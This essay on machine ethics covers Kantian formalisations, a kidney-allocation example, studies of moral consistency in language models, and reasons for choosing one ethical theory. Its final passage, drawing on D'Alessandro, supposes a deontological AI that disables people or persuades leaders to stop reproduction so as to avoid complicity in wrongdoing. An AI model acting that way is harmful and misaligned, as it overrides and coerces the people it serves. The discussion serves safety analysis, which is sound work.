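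McDonald doubted that machines could imagine a world in which everyone follows a plan, or judge what it is rational to believe. Language models now routinely answer hypothetical questions of this kind, so that objection is out of date. McDonald also objected that the principle rules out only plans that would defeat themselves, so it does not condemn ignoring people in need. One of Hooker and Kim's other principles would usually require helping, because it requires the agent to choose whichever act produces the most utility among those that pass the other tests.

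Another of Hooker and Kim's principles protects autonomy by forbidding plans that interfere with other people's ethical plans without their consent. Suppose a man intends to cross the road if no cars are coming. A passer-by interferes with that plan by pulling him off an empty road, but not by pulling him out of the path of a car he has not noticed. Hooker and Kim use the principle to dispute a verdict that the Andersons took from medical ethicists. A patient refuses a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, and a care system must decide whether to tell its supervisor. The ethicists thought telling would violate her autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that telling the supervisor does not in itself prevent the patient from doing anything she plans to do. This follows from their definition of autonomy, but a patient could reasonably object that the definition leaves out privacy,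 which matters to her. Applying their principles may require no intuitions, but choosing between rival definitions of autonomy seems to require them.

### Machine-checked verdicts

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) implements Korsgaard's reading of the formula of universal law in Isabelle, a program that finds and checks proofs. The implementation adds about 100 lines to an existing logic of obligation. It prohibits a maxim that would no longer achieve its goal if everyone adopted it.

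Isabelle proved that lying is wrong and that joking is permissible. The proof about lying assumes that a lie achieves its goal only if someone believes it, and that nobody will believe a statement if everyone lies about it. A joke does not need anyone to believe it, so the same assumptions do not prohibit joking. The program can list the facts behind each proof, so a critic can identify the one she rejects.

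While writing the theory as code, Singh also found that the formula leads to contradictions if it applies to maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". After Singh excluded these maxims, a checking tool confirmed that the system was consistent. The system also passed all eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, one of which requires that obligations never contradict each other. An earlier formal version by Moshe Kroy passed two. But Singh developed the system against those same tests, so passing them shows that it does what Singh intended and is weaker evidence that Kantians would accept its verdicts.

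Olson's more recent logic proves that the lying promise is wrong from three background facts:

1. Somebody else also wants money to travel.
2. A promise to repay gets the money only if the other person believes it.
3. People believe such promises only if nobody breaks them.

If everyone who wants travel money lies, at least one other person lies, so nobody believes promises and the liar gets nothing. The proof is valid, but it wrongly assumes that one other liar is enough to destroy trust in promises. People go on lending money although some borrowers cheat. A program can check every step of a moral argument without detecting a false premise like this one. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most". The proof would then also need an estimate of how much lying it takes to destroy trust.

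### The kidney case passes twice

The test is good at detecting abuses of a transplant list. Suppose a doctor exaggerates how ill her patient is to move the patient up the list. Like the borrower, she relies on others to be honest. If every doctor exaggerated, reports of urgency would carry no information, and exaggerating would no longer help.

In the choice between A and B, however, the test permits maxims that favour either patient. One such maxim, which favours A, is "when two patients need the same kidney, I will give it to the one who would gain most, in order to add as many years of life as possible". Another, which favours B, is "I will give it to the one who has waited longest, so that nobody has to wait indefinitely". Hospitals could all follow either maxim without defeating its purpose.

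Kantian ethics requires a program to apply whichever maxim it adopts in every case the maxim covers, so the program could not favour A on one day and B on another without a reason. But the theory does not determine which maxim to adopt, so two hospitals could choose different ones without either doing anything wrong.

The autonomy principle does not settle the matter either. McDonald objects that it is too strict, since it would forbid a guest at a party to take the last slice of brie if anyone else planned to eat it. Likewise, if each patient plans to receive this kidney, the hospital will interfere with someone's plan whatever it does. But if each patient plans to accept the kidney if the hospital offers it, neither choice interferes with a patient's plan.

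That leaves the utility principle, under which A gets the kidney on a simple count of expected years. However, Kim and colleagues allow that a rational agent might follow maximin. Whichever patient misses out is the worst-off, and A can expect 5 years without the kidney but B only 2, so under maximin B gets it. The decision therefore depends on whether the agent follows utilitarianism or maximin, which the consistency test does not settle.

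One of Kant's other versions of his principle, the Formula of Humanity, deals more directly with the surgeon who kills a visitor for his organs. It forbids using people merely as means, so it explains the wrong by what the surgeon does to the visitor, whether or not anyone finds out. McDonald thinks machine ethics should give this formula more weight, but admits that nobody has shown how a machine could distinguish using someone as a means from using them merely as a means. Even if a machine could, the formula would not decide between A and B, because the hospital does not use the patient who misses out.

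### Describing the maxim

The verdict can change with the description of the act. Singh gives the example of a man whose maxim is "when my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". Few people have that name, so trust would survive if all of them lied, and the maxim passes. Olson notes that a murderer could truthfully describe her act as destroying a collection of cells, which might also pass. A hospital manager who wants a kidney for his brother could likewise write a rule that gives priority to patients who, like his brother, are left-handed and were born on 3 May. His brother would still get the kidney if every hospital adopted the rule, so the rule would pass.

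Hooker and Kim try to block such tricks by requiring the most general description that is still true to the agent's reasoning. They imagine an ambulance driver who uses the siren to reach an appointment with his boss on time. He might say that his rule covers only meetings with his boss in heavy traffic, which are rare enough for the rule to pass. But if he would also use the siren to collect his children from day care, his real reason is that he is in a hurry and can get away with it. If all ambulance drivers did that, the city would crack down on them, so the plan fails.

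This works for people because we can ask what else they would do. It works less well for a program, which may contain only the narrow rule. If a program's only rule is to give priority to left-handed patients born on 3 May, testing it will not uncover a more general reason, because it contains none. Hooker and Kim can answer that we should examine the programmer's reasons, since they regard the programmer as the agent. Somebody then has to find out why the programmer wrote the code, as well as test it.

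Harmless acts can also fail the test. Suppose a patient goes to the clinic across town because it is usually quiet and she wants a short wait. If everyone with her aim went there, the crowd would make her wait longer, so her plan defeats itself just as the lying promise does. She could avoid this by describing her plan as going to whichever clinic has the shorter queue, which everyone could do successfully. That correction is sensible, but people look for it because they already know that visiting a quiet clinic is innocent. Singh mentions a similar dispute over a man who wants to marry a man. Critics say that his maxim fails because reproduction would stop if all men did the same, and Kantians answer that his real maxim is to marry the person he loves.

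Jonathan Dancy, who doubts that general principles can capture morality, objects that Kant's test evaluates maxims but gives no guidance on how to form them. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, sets out two replies. Barbara Herman argues that people learn through their upbringing which features of a situation call for moral attention, and form their maxims with those features in mind. Other Kantians appeal to practical judgement, the ability to relate a general rule to a particular case and revise the rule if necessary. For example, someone who believes in keeping promises may realise that she promised Toby $5,000 only because he threatened her, and then test a maxim about promises made under threat. Both replies describe accurately how people reason, but on both accounts people do much of their moral reasoning before they apply the consistency test.

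Sanwoolu suggests that language models have a working equivalent of practical judgement because they can identify which words in a text bear on which others. But linguistic relevance is not the same as moral relevance, and Sanwoolu's experiment shows how unstable the results can be. Sanwoolu gave Gemini, Google's language model, the case of Harry, who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini's first answer gave his maxim as using the oven even though it wastes energy, and classed his action as unethical. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, Gemini rated using the oven because he could not afford a better one as a maxim that might pass or fail, and using it just once while working towards something more sustainable as one that would probably pass. Gemini had no information about Harry's reasons, so its first verdict depended on a reason it had supplied. Designers who choose Kantian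 ethics to avoid framing effects could therefore still face them, because the verdict can change with the wording of the maxim.

### The murderer at the door

Kant held that people must not lie, even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. Critics think the universal-law test leads to this conclusion, because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would not believe the lies, and lying would no longer protect anyone.

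Korsgaard replies that a murderer who hopes for an honest answer has to conceal what he is doing. He assumes that the person at the door does not know his purpose, so he would believe the lie even in a world where everyone lies to people they know to be murderers. The maxim of lying to a liar can therefore be universalised. If he announces his plan, this argument no longer applies, and Korsgaard thinks the right response is to refuse to answer. Refusing may not save the victim if the murderer takes silence as a sign that she is inside.

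Singh's program reaches Korsgaard's conclusion that lying to the disguised murderer is permissible, but its proof supports Korsgaard less than it seems to. Singh supplied Korsgaard's assumptions about what the murderer would believe, and the proof did not use them. The program permitted the lie because the facts it had been given were not strong enough to prohibit it. Adding another fact could reverse such a verdict, so a designer should not treat "permitted" as a finding that an act is harmless.

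### When duties seem to collide

Kant denied that duties can conflict, since nobody can have a duty to do what she also has a duty not to do. Only the grounds of duty can conflict. On this view, A's larger gain and B's longer wait are both grounds, and the hospital has no duty to either patient until it has weighed these grounds. This avoids a contradiction, but the weighing is difficult, and Kant gave no scale for it.

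*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) points out that real sets of rules do produce conflicts. A town may require drivers to stop at stop signs but forbid them to stop in front of military bases, so a driver at a stop sign in front of a base cannot obey both rules. The paper treats Kant's claim as a demand on lawmakers, who must revise the rules until drivers can obey them all. They may do so in more than one way. Suppose a self-driving car must either hit five people crossing a motorway illegally or swerve and kill a motorcyclist. Manufacturers will program it to swerve if they have to pay for every death, but to carry straight on if people who were at fault cannot claim compensation. The paper considers either law legitimate if the authorities adopted it properly. Both give drivers and manufacturers consistent rules, but the motorcyclist's family could still ask why his life should depend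 on who pays compensation.

### Whether a machine can be Kantian

In 2009, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that building a Kantian machine would itself breach Kantian ethics. Kant's moral agents are free and give themselves the moral law. As *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* explains the objection, if a machine had that kind of freedom, forcing an ethical code on it would violate that freedom. If it didn't, it could only imitate ethical action and would not be genuinely Kantian.

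It matters little if a kidney program is not a Kantian agent. Hooker and Kim do not regard machines as full agents, so they ask which rules a human programmer can ethically put into one. Sanwoolu agrees that machines lack the free will and autonomy Kant required, but compares them to a child who tells the truth because her parents insist on it. The child does the right thing before she understands why, and a machine can likewise apply the universal-law test without acting from duty. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* instead proposes machines that respect legal duties, which concern outward behaviour and can be met from any motive.

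These replies answer Tonkens's objection for machines without freedom, but not for any future machine that has it. They also give up part of what made Kantian ethics distinctive. Olson recommends the theory because it evaluates purposes as well as acts, and so distinguishes a company that reduces pollution out of duty from one that does so for publicity. If the program has no purposes of its own, the theory can evaluate only its designer's purposes. Two hospitals could run identical programs, one to treat patients fairly and the other to avoid lawsuits, and the patients would notice no difference.

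### Testing several descriptions

A designer can reduce the problem of describing maxims by testing a rule under several honest descriptions, including the broadest one that fits the rule's purpose. The doctor who exaggerates her patient's illness fails the test whether she calls it helping a patient, gaming the list or filling in a form creatively, as long as the description includes that she expects others to believe a false report. A verdict that stays the same across descriptions is worth building into a machine. If the verdict changes, people have to decide which facts matter morally, and the program should show them the competing descriptions and the facts behind each result. Every reasonable description of rules A and B seems to pass, so the hospital must choose between them on other grounds, and it should do so before it knows which patients will benefit.

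## Ethical theories and consistency in language models

Language models can serve either approach. They learn from human writing, which is full of moral judgements, and a user can also tell them to follow a list of rules or reason by a named theory. Researchers can therefore test both approaches on one system, and can repeat a question far more often than a survey participant would tolerate. But developers replace their models every few months, so most published results describe models that are no longer current.

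### One rule and the whole rulebook

Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model from autumn 2026, can catch a violation when it checks a single rule but miss it when the same rule is part of a longer list. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave it a chatbot's reply to a parent who had asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot had called melatonin generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Haiku found a violation when it checked the reply against only a rule against regulated advice, but found none when it used the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document on how the company's models should behave, even though the document contains the same rule.

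All the models that Liao and colleagues tested became less consistent as the list of rules grew, nearly always because they became more lenient. Prompting them to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. A theory-led designer therefore cannot assume that consistent rules will produce consistent verdicts. If a hospital wrote forty allocation rules that never conflict, a model might enforce each one when asked about it alone but overlook several when asked about all forty.

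### Do a model's choices fit any ranking?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested the more basic question of whether a model's choices between wrongs fit any ranking at all. They used seven principles from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people care about morally: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In each prompt, they described violations of two principles and asked the model which was worse. They ran all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. They queried GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026.

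A language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce next, so Wasson and colleagues could compare the probabilities each model gave to the two answers. A set passed their weak test if some ranking of the seven principles agreed with the model's more probable answer in every pair. To pass the strict test, the model also had to give that answer a probability of at least 90 per cent every time.

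Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the weak test and 8 passed the strict one. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the weak test on 10 of its 12 sets and the strict test on 6. Random choices would hardly ever pass, because only about one in 416 possible patterns of choices fits a ranking (there are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, patterns and 7! = 5,040 rankings). Only 13 sets fitted a third model, in which a judge switches between several rankings, each internally consistent.

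However, swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, the swap moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad. A habit of choosing whichever violation comes first could also help a model pass, because it would produce a perfect ranking if the pairs always listed the principles in the same order. Swapping the order would then reverse that ranking. Order matters less in some other tasks, such as those in *ABHBench* (2026), which tests models that act as agents and reports order effects of at most 2 per cent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

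When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages hid the inconsistency between sets. Every model except Llama 4 had a clear average ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study had put the same two principles at the top and bottom. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. The voting system for self-driving cars avoids this problem because the car acts on the average, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice gets a single answer, which may not follow the average ranking.

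The experiment tested only immediate answers, without written reasoning. The physical harms were also somewhat more severe than the disloyal acts, so the averaged ranking may partly reflect severity. GPT-5.2 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model, as *RiskReason* (2026) dates GPT-6 Astra to September 2026.

### What models inherit and what they add

The largest test of everyday judgements used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had one model rewrite each post in 11 ways that kept the core conflict. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) then assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. In a further experiment, the researchers changed how they asked for the verdict but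 not the post.

| What changed | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three identical runs) | 8.3 per cent |
| A trivial detail or one sentence | 7.5 per cent |
| A short persuasive remark | 10.8 per cent |
| The narrative point of view | 24.3 per cent |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8 per cent |
| Instructions in a separate set-up message | 22.5 per cent |
| No instructions, free-form advice | 55.0 per cent |

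Trivial edits changed no more verdicts than repetition did. The figure for point of view is harder to interpret. It combines a third-person version, which changed 27.3 per cent of verdicts, with a new first-person version, which changed 21.3 per cent. The original posts were already in the first person, so a change of narrator cannot explain the second figure. But the new first-person version also removed the forum's slang and ended with "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's usual question. The models may have learned how that forum judges people, and judged differently without its slang and usual question.

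Models, like people, were least consistent on close cases. When a model had originally blamed no one, rewriting the post changed its verdict 54 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when it had blamed the other party. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. After the researchers replaced his closing question with a remark that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him. The remark is slight evidence of his attitude, so this is not purely a framing effect, but it is a large change for one sentence to cause.

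How the models were asked mattered most. They blamed the narrator in 38 per cent of cases when the instructions asked for a verdict, but in only 9 per cent when they received the post alone. A chatbot is therefore much less likely to blame someone who describes a quarrel to it than tests that ask for a verdict would suggest. Some of the 55 per cent comes from the difficulty of sorting free-form advice into categories, since two human annotators agreed on the category only 66 per cent of the time.

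Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent. Four of them, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen had all released newer models than those tested by April 2026, according to the model list in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026).

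These results show instability, but not whether it came from people. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people directly by giving 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models. An earlier version of the paper names GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, all of which had successors by 2025. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, usually preferring doing nothing to acting.

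In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same omission bias, as well as a bias towards answering "no" in every model except GPT-4o. The phrasing of a question could therefore change a model's decision even when the physical action stayed the same. For example, a model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should A get the kidney?" and "Should B get the kidney?"

People also prefer inaction, so models could have learned their bias towards inaction from people and exaggerated it. Whether this bias is a mistake depends on the moral theory, since many Kantians think that killing is worse than letting die. The bias towards answering "no" is a mistake on any theory. People did not share it, so it looks like an inconsistency that the machine added, like Delphi's verdict on genocide.

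Further evidence suggests that models do not simply reproduce human judgement. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, and the match between human and model ratings fell significantly. Models may have matched people well on the original scenarios partly because the wording was familiar. A designer who wants to save money by surveying a model instead of the public should therefore check the match on new cases.

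Models also fail to treat like cases alike. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine models faced dilemmas about people who differed in characteristics protected by anti-discrimination rules. All nine showed significant biases, but the direction varied with the model and the dilemma. Open-source models showed stronger preferences for marginalised groups, so their biases do not seem to simply copy common prejudice.

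### Contradictions within one theory

If models judge inconsistently without an ethical theory, using one might make them more consistent. *Incoherent by Design?* tested whether models contradict themselves when every prompt about a case uses the language of the same theory. The researchers wrote four scenarios. For each one, they wrote three prompts about duties, three about outcomes and three about character, without naming deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics. Three models answered all 36 prompts.

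To find contradictions, the researchers turned the answers into logic:

1. AI agents and human annotators translated each answer into statements with symbols for what is necessary, possible or obligatory.
2. The researchers compared the three answers that a model gave to the same scenario under the same theory, which makes three pairs.
3. They counted the pairs whose statements conflicted.

In one scenario, a library manager had limited funds. Llama generated one answer in which spreading the money evenly across branches was obligatory, and another in which favouring the busiest branches might be justified. These answers conflict if the obligation is strict, because favouring the busiest branches would then be forbidden.

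With three models, there were nine pairs for each scenario and theory. The conflicts were distributed as follows:

| Scenario | Duties | Outcomes | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to comfort a dying mother with dementia | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Dividing a library budget | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Funding care for dying children or a screening clinic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dismissing a remorseful employee | 0 | 3 | 1 |
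| Total out of 36 | 9 | 7 | 3 |

The paper's headline figure of 78 per cent comes from the top row, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 per cent.

Even the seven are doubtful, because the researchers did not ask the same thing in every prompt about the mother. In one, they described lying to her as a breach of the duty to tell the truth and asked whether "this" was morally correct. In another, they described telling her the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect her, and asked whether that was morally correct. They also counted slight differences between answers as conflicts. In one answer, Llama made the verdict depend on motives and consequences, and in another on weighing honesty against harm and long-term effects. The researchers counted this as a conflict because the first answer describes a state of affairs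 and the second states an obligation, but most readers would take both for the same cautious view.

The low figures also call for caution, because a model that hedges every answer will rarely contradict itself. All three models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) were small, open ones from 2023 to 2025, well behind the leading models of 2026. Since every prompt used the language of some ethical theory, the experiment cannot show whether such language makes answers more or less consistent.

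### Training a model to argue from theories

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, trained a model to argue from ethical theories. Their paper, *Consistency Is Not Validity*, uses 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature, including *Les Misérables*. A logic program confirmed that in each dilemma a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 argued every dilemma from five standpoints: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the arguments it rated higher.

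The trained model was less sensitive to the order of the options. On ambiguous cases from a separate benchmark, reversing the order changed 6.6 per cent of its verdicts, down from 14.3 per cent before training. But it was still about as likely to side with whoever told the story (44.0 per cent, compared with 45.3 before). It accepted users' questionable framing of a problem more often, up from 5.2 to 7.5 per cent, and its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent.

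A model can become less sensitive to order without becoming less sensitive to who is speaking. The training also seems to have taught the model a style more than an ethical theory. Its answers used "must" and "should" much more often and had far fewer qualifications, but the answers that were supposed to be Kantian used less Kantian vocabulary. Training was not necessary to reduce sensitivity to order. When the untrained model was first given four well-chosen examples, order changed only 2.1 per cent of its verdicts, but it accepted the user's framing in 29 per cent of cases.

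### Which theories models favour

*MOREBENCH* (2025) is the main source for the claim that language models are partial to certain theories. For this benchmark, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. A criterion might require the reasoning to identify a particular consideration or to avoid a harmful recommendation, and the experts gave each one a positive or negative weight. Another model checked which criteria each answer's reasoning met. The 14 models tested included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading models of mid-2025. The models satisfied 72 to 86 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 27 to 65 per cent of those for weighing considerations against each other logically.

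A separate set of 150 cases tested reasoning under five theories, with 30 cases for each. The models averaged 65.9 per cent on Kantian ethics and 64.8 on Bentham's act utilitarianism, but 58.0 on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7 on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. The models' scores were closer together on the fifth theory, Scanlon's contractualism.

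The paper calls this partiality, but the prompts told the models which theory to use. The scores therefore measure how well models apply a theory on request, not whether they favour it. Each theory also had its own cases and criteria, so some of the gap may come from harder questions. The gap isn't inevitable, since one Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, scored above 72 per cent on both virtue ethics and contractarianism. The finding is useful to designers because it shows that telling a model to follow a theory works better for some theories than for others.

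Finding out which theory models favour when nobody names one requires a different test, and the evidence conflicts. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested that small 2024 model on 31 versions of the trolley problem. It recommended intervening to save the larger number in 19, recommended against it in one, and made no definite recommendation in 11. They also cite a study by Hui and others that found seven models inclined towards utilitarianism by default. Yet the models that Cheung and colleagues tested on realistic dilemmas preferred inaction, which a utilitarian would often reject. A model's utilitarian answers to one type of case may therefore predict little about its answers to another.

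Judgements of single acts show a clearer pattern. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing from 0 to 4 and compared the ratings with those of a representative American sample. On average, the models were harsher than the respondents on violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient on disloyalty, disobedience and impurity. For almost all developers, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis could not establish which stage of training caused this, but the result gives reason to doubt that better models will reflect public opinion more faithfully. The newest models in the comparison date from early 2025, and the trend may not have continued.

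### Rules and consequences inside a model

A model's answers alone do not show whether it treats rules and consequences as different kinds of reason. Models represent text internally as long lists of numbers, and researchers can search these for a direction, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases, that tracks some feature of the text. Shi (2026) used this method in *Rule vs. Consequence* on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral). Some questions began with a social rule and asked whether an action was acceptable under it. Others asked whether the action was acceptable given its effects on those involved.

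Shi found one direction that tracked whether a question was about rules or consequences, and another that tracked whether the right answer was to permit or prohibit the act. The two directions were almost unrelated in all three models, with a correlation below 0.04, so the models did not simply represent questions about rules as stricter ones. Shi also wrote ten scenarios in which the rule and the consequences supported opposite answers. Adjusting Qwen's internal numbers along the first direction raised its correct answers about rules from four to seven out of ten, while its correct answers about consequences stayed at eight.

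Shi explicitly rejects the conclusion that these models contain a Kantian part and a utilitarian part. If a model's numbers separate the two kinds of question, the model has distinguished two ways of asking, which is different from adopting a theory. The rules in the experiment were ordinary norms, such as being careful around unfamiliar animals, and did not involve Kant's test of whether everyone could act on a maxim.

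The distinction may even be partly a matter of wording. On newly worded questions, a detector based on the model's internal numbers identified the type of question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a simple keyword search. When questions mentioned neither rules nor consequences, the direction did not predict which kind of reasoning the model would use. A designer therefore cannot yet inspect a model like this to find out which theory it follows.

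### Why right answers are not enough

A model could give acceptable answers in every test and still be a poor guide, if it reached them for reasons that will not hold in new cases. Haas and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, distinguish moral performance, which means producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means producing them because of the considerations that matter morally. UAB Reporter (2026), a university publication that interviewed one of the paper's authors, the philosopher Joshua May, describes three obstacles to testing for competence:

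- Models have probably read the standard test questions, along with experts' commentary on them.
- Small changes in the format of a question can reverse their answers.
- Moral views differ between cultures and areas of life, so there may be no single answer key.

For the first two problems, Haas and colleagues recommend unfamiliar cases in which researchers vary one detail at a time. The verdict should change with some details, such as whether a lie to one's spouse is part of a surprise party, but not with others, such as whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. May does not think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

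Even if a patient cares only about who gets the kidney, the reasons for a program's choice matter because a hospital can test only a small sample of the cases the program will handle. The results are a good guide to the rest only if the program responds to the right features. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) found that six leading models generally reasoned better than people without philosophical training about short, tidy cases of the usual kind. But when the morally relevant facts were buried among irrelevant ones, several models were significantly worse than people at picking them out. Real medical notes are much more like the second kind of case.

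In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethics of language models. Three-quarters compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, and 41 per cent tested consistency. Only 19 per cent tested whether a user could steer a model towards a different moral outlook, which a designer working from an ethical theory would need to know. By their count, just one paper required models to find the relevant facts in raw information.

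Consistency can also be misleading in close cases. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State-led study, compares leading models with people on who should get a single kidney. It reports that the models gave priority to very different features of the patients and showed little of the indecision that people express. A model that names the same patient every time might look more reliable than a person who wavers, even though wavering may be the more accurate response to two nearly equal claims. A hospital that tests a model should therefore check that it reports a tie in close cases but not in clear ones.

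## What could justify building in one ethical theory

A designer who builds an ethical theory into a machine should give the people the machine affects a reason for choosing that theory over its rivals. The designer might say that the theory is true, that it is easy to program, that it makes machines safe, that people trust it, or that it is fair to impose on people who disagree. Consistency cannot justify the choice, because a program could follow any of the theories, or a monstrous one, consistently.

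### Truth

The most direct reason to build in an ethical theory would be that it is true. If utilitarianism were true, for example, a program that allocated kidneys by any other theory would sometimes give one to the wrong patient. But the people who have studied ethical theories longest disagree about which is true.

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a survey from 2020. They invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take part, and 1,785 completed it. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one view:

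| | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0 per cent | 25.0 per cent |
| Deontology | 32.1 per cent | 19.7 per cent |
| Consequentialism | 30.6 per cent | 21.4 per cent |

Another 18.2 per cent gave some other answer. The options are also broad. Deontology, for example, covers both Kant's followers and those of W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several basic duties and must weigh them against each other. Support for any single theory that a designer could program is therefore lower than the table suggests. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept the complaint that their answer options often overlapped or left views out.

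If exactly one of these three views is correct, at least 63 per cent of the respondents do not lean towards it. In that case, working as a philosopher does not reliably lead people to the true theory, and a designer who feels sure they have found it should be able to explain what most of the respondents have missed. But disagreement does not show that there is no truth to find, or that the three views are equally likely. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer their figures as guidance, because they think it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. The ranking also varies between groups of philosophers. As D'Alessandro (2024) notes in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, deontology did best among specialists in ethics, although virtue ethics led among philosophers in general. And 26 per cent of respondents leaned towards moral anti-realism, roughly the view that no ethical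 theory is objectively true.

Philosophers agree more about some cases than about theories. In the trolley problem, 63 per cent would flip the switch that kills one person to save five, and 13 per cent would not. When saving the five requires pushing a man off a footbridge, 56 per cent would not push him and 22 per cent would. A designer could build in a verdict that most philosophers share without knowing which theory explains it. However, philosophers' ratings of the switch case change with the order of the questions.

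### Ease of programming

Virtue ethics is the most popular option among philosophers, but none of the early ethical machines relied on it alone, probably for technical reasons. Utilitarianism produces a number that a computer can maximise, and a rule can be written as a condition that a program checks. D'Alessandro adds that logicians already have well-developed systems for reasoning about duties, whereas virtue ethics has no widely accepted formulation that makes straightforward predictions about safety. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) treats the difficulty of programming a "virtuous" machine as a criticism of theories based on virtue or care, because he thinks it reveals how little practical guidance they give.

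There is a reasonable argument for this preference. A theory cannot guide a machine that cannot apply it, and a hospital cannot use a procedure that would take a billion years to run. But this is a reason to exclude some theories, not to adopt one of the rest. A rule that gives the kidney to the patient whose surname comes first in the alphabet would be very easy to program, and nobody thinks this counts in the rule's favour. If A loses the kidney under a theory that the hospital chose because it was easy to implement, A has good reason to complain.

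The technical advantage of theories that can be written as formulas has also shrunk, because developers can now train a language model on a description of a virtue in ordinary language. However, models apply some theories better than others.

### Safety

Deontology looks safer than utilitarianism because it prohibits many harmful acts even when they would produce more well-being. D'Alessandro argues that a machine that follows deontology could still be dangerous. He calls a machine morally aligned if plausible moral rules guide its behaviour, and safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. A machine can be either without the other. A dishonest, abusive chatbot that only a few researchers can talk to is safe but immoral. A machine that strictly follows a respectable moral theory might sacrifice human test subjects, which would make it aligned but unsafe.

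His main target is moderate deontology, which holds that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. This explains why it is wrong to kill one person to save one other, but perhaps not to save a million. It also supports an argument against having children, which in paraphrase runs:

1. Having a child brings into existence someone who will feel both pain and pleasure.
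2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The benefits of being born are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So having children is wrong.

Suppose a typical life contains 100 units of good and 40 of bad. If harms count double, the bad comes to 80 and having a child is permissible, but if they count triple, it comes to 120 and having a child is wrong. The weight a designer gives to harms would therefore determine whether the machine's theory permits humanity to continue. A lower weight avoids the conclusion that having a child is wrong, but D'Alessandro points out that the closer harms and benefits are to counting equally, the more the theory resembles consequentialism.

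A machine that only disapproved of having children would not be a threat. Most deontologists also think that each agent should avoid doing wrong, rather than minimise wrongdoing by others. But D'Alessandro describes ways a powerful machine might go further. If it expected people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings, for example by settling other planets, it might disable those people first to avoid taking part in a greater wrong. Or, without using force, it might persuade a small group of leaders that reproduction should stop.

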